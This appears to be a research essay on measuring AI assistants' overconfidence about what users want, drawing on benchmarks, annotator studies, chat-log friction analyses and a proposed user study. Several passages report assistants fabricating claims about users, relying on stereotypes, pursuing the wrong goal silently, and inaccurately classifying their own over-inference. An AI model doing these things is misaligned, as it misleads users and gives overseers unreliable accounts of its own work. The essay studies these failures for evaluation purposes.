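| Reasonable: one common-sense step | A user watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl | 33% |
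| Stereotype: relies on a group | A software engineer has a modern, functional apartment | 11% |
| Fabricated: no basis | A climber with a cat wants a partner who loves adventure | 31% |

The last two categories count as "over-inference". The over-inference rate was between 35% and 49% for every model and averaged 41.6% across the 12 sources of the 143,616 claims. The rate varied by task, from 27% for gifts to 58% for descriptions of the home. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

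Over-inference is related to overconfidence because both involve treating a guess as knowledge. But the label depends only on whether the three facts support the claim, so a claim that matches the hidden profile can still count as fabricated. Calibration depends on how closely the assistant's stated probabilities match how often its claims are true. If 80% of software engineers have modern apartments, an assistant that gives a probability of 0.80 that an engineer has one is calibrated, even though the claim is a stereotype. An assistant can also make a reasonable inference but be overconfident in it, for example by being 99% sure that someone who watches anime at 4 a.m. is a night owl when only 60% of such people are.

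The two measures could rank groups of users differently. A third of the invented people fit common stereotypes and another third defy them. Guesses based on stereotypes should be right more often for the first group, but the over-inference rate was higher for that group (44.8%) than for the second (37.0%).

The tasks also invite guesses. One prompt asks the assistant to describe what it *thinks* the user's home looks like, and the instructions call for specific details. The assistant may sound confident because it is following those instructions, and the responses include no probabilities that would show how confident it was.

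Models' classifications of the claims in their own responses could differ widely from the judge's. Qwen3-8B counted 13% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge counted 49%. Kimi K2.5 counted 58%, and the judge 43%. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it, but the sample is small and the results are also consistent with no relationship. Within most models, self-reports were better at identifying which responses had the most over-inference.

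### How far to trust the annotators

In the sentence-pair study by Baan and colleagues, the hundred people who labelled each pair gave their own judgments, so the prediction target was the distribution of those judgments. An annotator who labels a stranger's request is instead guessing what someone else wants. Agreement between annotators doesn't establish that their guess is correct, because they may all lack the same information.

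Vote shares can also hide doubt that all annotators share. Suppose they all know that 60% of people who send the downloads message want sorting. If each annotator picks the most likely goal, the vote for sorting is unanimous, and an accurate belief of 60% again looks too cautious. Asking annotators to divide 100 points among the goals would preserve their doubt.

Annotator carelessness has the opposite effect. Suppose a request is clear, but 10% of annotators choose among four options at random. The correct goal then gets 92.5% of the votes. An assistant that gives it 0.99 and splits the rest evenly would have a gap of 0.37 against those votes, even though it was slightly underconfident about the user's goal. The votes are therefore a useful reference distribution only if the evaluator can separate ambiguity from error, for example by asking the same annotators again later.

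Some datasets avoid the problem by having annotators write the requests. In M-CID, a coronavirus dataset included in IntentGrasp, the writer presumably knew what each message meant, but nobody needed the answer. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) tests whether a model responds consistently to different wordings of the same intent and differently to different intents. Among five Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones generally did better. Consistency doesn't establish that a model has the right intent, because it could misread every wording in the same way.

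An evaluator can check annotators' calibration directly by asking people to record their goal privately as they write a request, then giving the request and its context to annotators. The evaluator can treat the annotators' average probabilities as a belief and calculate its entropy and its surprisal at the recorded goals. If the annotators have a large overconfidence gap, a model's agreement with them is not evidence that the model is calibrated. The agreement rates behind IntentGrasp's human score can't replace this check, because they compare annotators with one another rather than with the recorded goals.

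### Adding a probability question

Most of these benchmarks could measure overconfidence if models also gave probabilities. IntentGrasp is the easiest to adapt because its options are already listed. The model would divide a probability of 1 among them, and the evaluator would calculate the overconfidence gap. The full set has about 9,300 items with one correct answer. If individual surprisals varied by about 1 nat around their expected values, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.01 nats, small enough to compare subject areas as well. For items with several correct answers, the model could give a separate probability for each option being correct.

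The hard subset would be misleading for this purpose. Suppose a calibrated model has 90% confidence in each of its answers to 1,000 items and gets 100 of them wrong. On a benchmark made from those 100 items, the model would have 90% confidence and no correct answers. The same bias would affect other models to the extent that they make the same mistakes.

Even on the full set, the result would apply only to choices from a list that contains the right answer. Randomly chosen wrong options are often easy to dismiss, and an assistant reading a user's message has to think of the alternatives itself. To test whether the model leaves any probability for a goal it hasn't been shown, the evaluator could remove the correct option from some items and add "none of these" to all of them.

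Given a list of interpretations, the model could assign a probability to each one and to the user meaning something else. An evaluator with a set of valid answers could then measure how much probability the model put on invalid interpretations. To test how the model divided the rest, the evaluator would also need to know which interpretation each user intended.

An evaluator could extend MirageBench by asking the model how likely each of its claims is to be true. The judge already marks claims as correct, partly correct, incorrect or impossible to verify against the profile, so the evaluator could compare the stated probabilities with the share of claims marked correct. The unverifiable claims would have to be left out, and the model may be least reliable on those.

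## Corrections and complaints in real conversations

A repair turn is a message that corrects or restates a request the assistant misunderstood. For example, after an assistant sorts a user's downloads folder, the user might reply, "No, I meant move everything to the external drive." Evaluators can then use the user's own words, rather than an annotator's guess, to determine what the first message meant. But many users never correct a misunderstanding, and those who do may differ from the rest.

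### From a correction back to the goal

An evaluator can turn a repair into evidence about calibration in four steps:

1. Find the repair turn, either by searching for phrases such as "no, I meant" or by having a language model read each conversation.
2. Work out from it what the user wanted when they sent the original request.
3. Score the assistant's first response from 0 to 2 for doing what the words said, and again from 0 to 2 for meeting the reconstructed goal.
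4. Show the model the conversation up to the original request, ask for its probabilities over the possible goals, and calculate the surprisal of the reconstructed one.

The two scores separate a misread goal from poor work. Sorting is a fair response to "clean up my downloads folder", so it would score 2 for following the words and 0 for meeting the goal. An assistant that crashed halfway through would score low on both. The scores don't measure confidence, so the evaluator also needs the probabilities. The belief those probabilities describe may differ from the one behind the original action, especially if the company has updated the model since.

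A language model can make mistakes at any of these steps. If it reconstructs the wrong goal and a judge treats that goal as the truth, the model's mistake counts against the assistant. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) describes a benchmark that could test the reconstruction. The benchmark adds faults such as vagueness or a factual error to simulated users' requests and records the true goal and the literal meaning, which the agent never sees. An evaluator could count how often the reconstruction recovers the true goal, then have people check a sample of real conversations.

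Not every complaint concerns the goal. The table gives some invented replies to the assistant that sorted the folder.

| User's reply | Likely problem | What it reveals about the original goal |
|---|---|---|
| "No, I meant move everything to the external drive" | The assistant misread the goal | The user wanted the files moved |
| "You put my invoices in with the photos" | The assistant sorted badly | The user probably did want sorting |
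| "Actually, just delete the old ones" | The user may have changed their mind | Uncertain |
| "What did you just do?" | The user didn't understand the result | Almost nothing |
| "That's wrong" | Unclear | Very little |

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) searches chat logs for users who repeat or reword a request, or ask the assistant to explain itself, and treats these as signs that the user is finding the conversation difficult. Another study could count the same reworded request as evidence that the assistant misread the user's goal.

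Repair is also a normal part of conversation. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which people began a repair about every 1.4 minutes. A single repair, like a single wrong guess, doesn't indicate overconfidence.

In a long conversation, a complaint may not reveal which inference was wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) models a conversation as a series of inferences, each of which can rule out some of the things the user might want. In its example, the assistant wrongly rules out the flight the user wants, which leaves after 6 p.m. Every flight it then suggests is wrong, but the user's rejection doesn't identify the faulty inference. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure of each of three unrelated inferences, about the time, the airport and the airline. If those probabilities are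 accurate, all three inferences are right 73% of the time. After a rejection, each has a 37% chance of being wrong, so an evaluator who always blamed the departure time would usually be mistaken.

### Friction in 249,834 conversations

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often conversations run into trouble. The Stanford researchers studied a random sample of 249,834 Claude.ai chatbot conversations from between April 25 and May 9, 2026. Anthropic processed them with Clio, a tool in which a language model labels each conversation and groups similar ones. The researchers saw only the groups. The sample excludes Anthropic's agent products, such as Claude Code.

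The paper defines friction as anything that impedes or slows a user's progress towards their goal, including incorrect outputs, failed attempts and misunderstandings. The model classified 49.7% of conversations as containing friction. It then described the cause, what the user did next, and whether the friction led to progress.

| Cause | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| The user left out information | 18.8% |
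| The user had adversarial intent | 0.6% |
| The model lacked a capability | 28.5% |
| The model made something up | 8.3% |
| Other causes on the model's side (calculated) | 1.8% |
| The user left out information and the model misinterpreted the request | 42.0% |

Missing information therefore played a part in 60.8% of conversations with friction, or about 30% of all conversations. In about 21% of all conversations, the assistant also interpreted the missing information wrongly. Users' wrong assumptions were among the causes the model could name, but Shao and colleagues don't report their share separately.

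The 21% is not a rate of overconfidence, because the data include no probabilities.

Users took active steps to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. The researchers grouped these responses using a scheme from *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, by Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues. In 49.7% of the conversations with friction, users made a direct repair, such as correcting the model or supplying more information. In 22.3% they restated the request, and in 0.8% they started again in the same chat. Since 49.7% of all conversations also had friction, direct repairs occurred in about a quarter of all conversations. But these include pasting in text that the model couldn't open and correcting factual errors, so many of the repairs aren't evidence that the model misread a goal.

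A user can also complain without explaining how to fix the problem. *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (Illingworth, 2026) applied the Stanford categories to 366 of Illingworth's own sessions with Claude Code. In 71.8% of the moments when something went wrong, he said so but left the model to work out the fix. This is one person's record of different work, but it suggests that a complaint may contain little information.

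The labels have had little testing. For each type of label, the researchers compared a model's answers with their own on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Initial agreement was 56%, and they revised the instructions until it reached 100% on the same conversations. Even if these had been new conversations, a labeller that is right 74% of the time would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. The researchers also couldn't check the labels on the Claude.ai conversations, because Clio had already grouped those conversations.

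### Failures without a complaint

The other half of the conversations were not necessarily successful. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, searched 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 for failures that users didn't mention. Their labels indicate a failure in 62,557 conversations. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these and did in 12%, while the remaining 9% were mixed.

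In one common type of error, the "silent mismatch", the assistant pursues the wrong goal but gives a response plausible enough that the user doesn't comment on it. The user may not have noticed, may have decided the result was good enough, or may have fixed it themselves.

The 79% figure is high partly because the user sent only one message in 63% of the conversations, leaving no later message in which to complain. Among conversations with several messages, 50% of failures had no overt sign.

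Language models also produced these labels. Three models tagged each conversation for signals such as frustration or an acknowledged correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether there had been a failure from a summary of the tags, without seeing the conversation. Given the same summaries, GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude in 94% of a sample of 10,000 conversations, but agreement was 86% when both models read the conversations directly. Both figures measure agreement between the two models, not agreement with the users, who alone knew what they had wanted.

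Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the original single-message requests to see whether they fail in the same way. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most failures were still invisible, but this was almost guaranteed because no user saw the new answers and could object to them. The tags for unstated guesses are more informative. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, responses tagged as making a silent assumption fell from 15.8% to 10.0%, and those tagged as going ahead without clarifying fell from 39.5% to 21.7%.

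### How silence distorts calibration

Suppose an assistant sorts the folders of 100 people who sent the downloads message. As before, 60 wanted sorting, 8 wanted duplicates deleted, 12 wanted old files deleted and 20 wanted the files moved. In this invented example, half of the 40 misunderstood users correct the assistant. Of the 20 who wanted their files moved, 15 complain because the folder is still full. Only 2 of the 8 who wanted duplicates deleted and 3 of the 12 who wanted old files deleted complain.

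The table compares three ways of using these conversations to test the assistant's belief, which gives sorting 0.90.

| What the evaluator does | Apparent accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats silence as approval | 80% | 10 points | 0.41 |
| Uses only conversations with a correction | 0% | 90 points | 3.33 |
| Learns every user's goal | 60% | 30 points | 1.08 |

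Treating a user's silence as approval makes the assistant look far better calibrated than it is. Studying only corrections makes it look worse than it is, because the goal it considered most likely is wrong in every case. Corrections therefore provide good examples of misunderstanding but can't show how common it is.

The corrections also misrepresent what the misunderstood users wanted. In three quarters of the corrections, the user asks for the files to be moved, although only half of the misunderstood users wanted that. If the company retrained the assistant on these corrections, it would learn to expect too few requests for deletion.

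Complaint rates can rank assistants in the wrong order. Suppose a second assistant misreads only 30 of 100 users, but its errors are more obvious and 24 of the 30 complain. Its apparent accuracy is 76%, below the first assistant's 80%, even though its true accuracy is 70% and the first assistant's is 60%. A falling complaint rate can mean that an assistant understands people better or that its mistakes have become harder to spot. The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. Potts and Sudhof found that silent mismatches were especially associated with creative writing, and visible failures were especially associated with software development, where users can often tell that something doesn't work.

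More logs of the same kind won't correct the bias, so an evaluator needs to contact some of the silent users. In the example, 20 of the 80 silent users wanted something other than sorting. A random sample of the 80 would show that about a quarter had been misunderstood, which implies about 20 silent errors. Adding these to the 20 corrections gives the true total of 40. This works only if the users who reply resemble those who don't.

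### Asking users what they wanted

The timing of the question affects the answer. Some users may change their account of what they wanted after seeing the result. If 10 of the 40 misunderstood users decide afterward that they had wanted sorting, measured accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. Others who did want sorting may say they didn't once they can't find their files. A later report is good evidence of whether the user is satisfied, but weaker evidence of what the original message meant.

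Asking users about their goal before they write the request avoids this problem, but they may then write a clearer request than they otherwise would, which removes the ambiguity the evaluator wants to study. It is better to ask after the user has sent the message and before any reply appears, because the wording is then fixed and the assistant hasn't influenced the goal. The user should first answer in their own words, since a menu might suggest a goal they hadn't considered.

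Asking people again after they see the result would measure how much their accounts change. *OnGoal* (2025) used a related method, in which 20 participants judged whether a model's responses satisfied particular goals and could revise their judgments after the task. People may change their answers because they reconsidered the response or because their view of the goal changed, so an evaluator should ask about each separately.

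*ThoughtTrace* (2026) comes closer to recording goals as they occur. It collected real users' thoughts alongside their messages to language models, and reports that the thoughts differed from the messages and were difficult for language models to infer. This supports asking users what they meant instead of relying on a model to infer it. However, thoughts include more than goals, and a model that infers them poorly is overconfident only if it also assigns its inferences probabilities that are too high.

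### When the goal moves or hasn't formed

A later message can describe a new goal instead of an old one. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, distinguish three kinds of development:

- **Reveal:** someone looking for a restaurant adds that they are vegan. The goal was the same all along.
- **Revision:** they change the location from New York to Brooklyn.
- **Switch:** they stop searching and ask the assistant to book a table.

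An evaluator can use the new information in a reveal to test the assistant's earlier belief, but after a revision or a switch, that belief may still have been right when the assistant held it. Suppose an assistant understood 90 of 100 users correctly and the other 10 corrected it. Then 10 of the 90 changed their minds. If the evaluator counts all 20 messages as corrections, an assistant with an accurate confidence of 90% looks overconfident by 10 points. Users who stay silent about a misunderstanding cause the opposite error, so the two errors could cancel and go unnoticed.

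Repairs and amendments can be hard to tell apart. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) compared an automatic labeller with three experts on 1,315 user messages. The labeller agreed with the experts 87.88% of the time but mistook repairs for amendments in 9.09% of cases. The distinction depended on whether the user explicitly blamed the assistant for the needed change. Polite users often don't, so even the experts' labels may not reflect whether the assistant was at fault.

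Calibration still has a clear meaning when users' goals change, provided that each probability refers to a particular time. A belief about what the user wants now should match their current goal, and is separate from a forecast of what they will want at the end. Suppose an assistant gives a probability of 0.95 that a user currently wants New York, and a fifth of users with that goal later choose somewhere else. Its forecast that the user will finally choose New York should then be about 0.76. Neither number is overconfident, and an evaluator who scores the 0.95 against the final choice is treating a belief about the current goal as a forecast.

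Tack and colleagues built conversations in which the user's goal is known at every turn. They took problems with checkable answers and invented earlier versions of each, which the simulated user revises until reaching the original problem. GPT-5.5 answered 99.0% of the mathematics problems correctly when it received them in one message and 80.5% after six reveals, revisions and switches. Lower accuracy doesn't always mean the model misread the goal. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to 0% on software tasks, and it often ran out of permitted tool calls. Since the simulation stores each version of the goal, an evaluator could ask the model for its probabilities after every message and score them against the goal at that moment.

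*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) has a useful control for such a test. Across 414 tasks, it pairs conversations in which a simulated user considers the same change to a requirement, then accepts it in one and rejects it in the other. The two conversations are identical until that decision, so no assistant could know what the user will decide. Afterwards, the assistant's belief should move towards the new requirement if the user accepted the change and return to the old requirement if the user rejected it. An assistant that becomes sure of the change as soon as someone mentions it would be overconfident in every pair, because the user accepts the change in only one of the two conversations.

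Some users haven't yet decided the details of their goal. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) simulates people who have a hierarchy of wishes but can state only the ones they have discovered. A user may know they want a poem about autumn without having decided whether it should rhyme. If an assistant assigns a probability of 0.90 to "wants a rhyming poem", no fact about the user makes that right or wrong. An evaluator could add "undecided" to the list of possible goals and score the assistant on that too.

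Scoring the assistant's belief against the user's eventual choice is riskier. An assistant that expects the user to want a rhyming poem will probably write one, and the user may come to like it. The prediction then comes true partly because the assistant acted on it. DiscoverLLM improved satisfaction and efficiency by exploring options with users in a study of 75 people, but satisfaction with a finished piece doesn't show what someone wanted at the start.

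### The smallest study that would measure it

A search of arXiv found no study of a deployed assistant that recorded both its probabilities over goals and the goals its users confirmed. The search could easily have missed one, and companies may have unpublished records. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-Based ChatBots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) used logged conversations to improve how chatbots respond to underspecified requests. But they use "miscalibrated" to describe habits such as guessing or hedging, and their cases with known preferences were synthetic.

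A small study could fill the gap by concentrating on one kind of request with a short list of goals and actions that are easy to undo, such as organising files:

1. A random sample of consenting users sends requests as usual.
2. Before acting, the assistant records a probability for each goal, including "something else" and "undecided". The user doesn't see these.
3. Before the reply appears, the user states their goal in their own words and then picks the closest match from the list. The assistant doesn't see the answer.
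4. The assistant acts, and the researchers record any correction.
5. A random half of the users answer the question again after seeing the result.

A further random group should go through the same process without any questions, to show whether being asked changes how people behave.

About 400 confirmed goals would be enough for a first estimate. If the assistant were as overconfident as in the downloads example, the standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points for accuracy and 0.09 nats for the overconfidence gap. The assistant would have misunderstood about 160 of these users, enough to estimate the share who complain with a standard error of at most 4 percentage points. Researchers could use that share to adjust the complaint rates in ordinary logs of similar requests. If only half of the users answered the question, researchers would need to ask 800 and check whether those who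 ignored it corrected the assistant more or less often than those who answered.

The main risk is to privacy, because a goal can be more sensitive than the request. Someone who asks for help clearing a work folder may be preparing to resign. The assistant's probabilities are sensitive too, since a record of a suspected resignation could harm the user even if the suspicion was wrong.

The researchers can calculate the gap without keeping the text. For each conversation, they can store the surprisal of the confirmed goal, the entropy of the belief, the highest probability given to any goal, whether that goal was right and whether the user made a correction. These five values don't reveal what the user wanted, but nobody can use them to check whether the researchers matched users' descriptions to the right goals. Shao and colleagues faced a similar limit because they saw only grouped data. One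 compromise is to keep the full text of perhaps 50 conversations, with separate consent and a fixed deletion date, and have two people check the matches independently.
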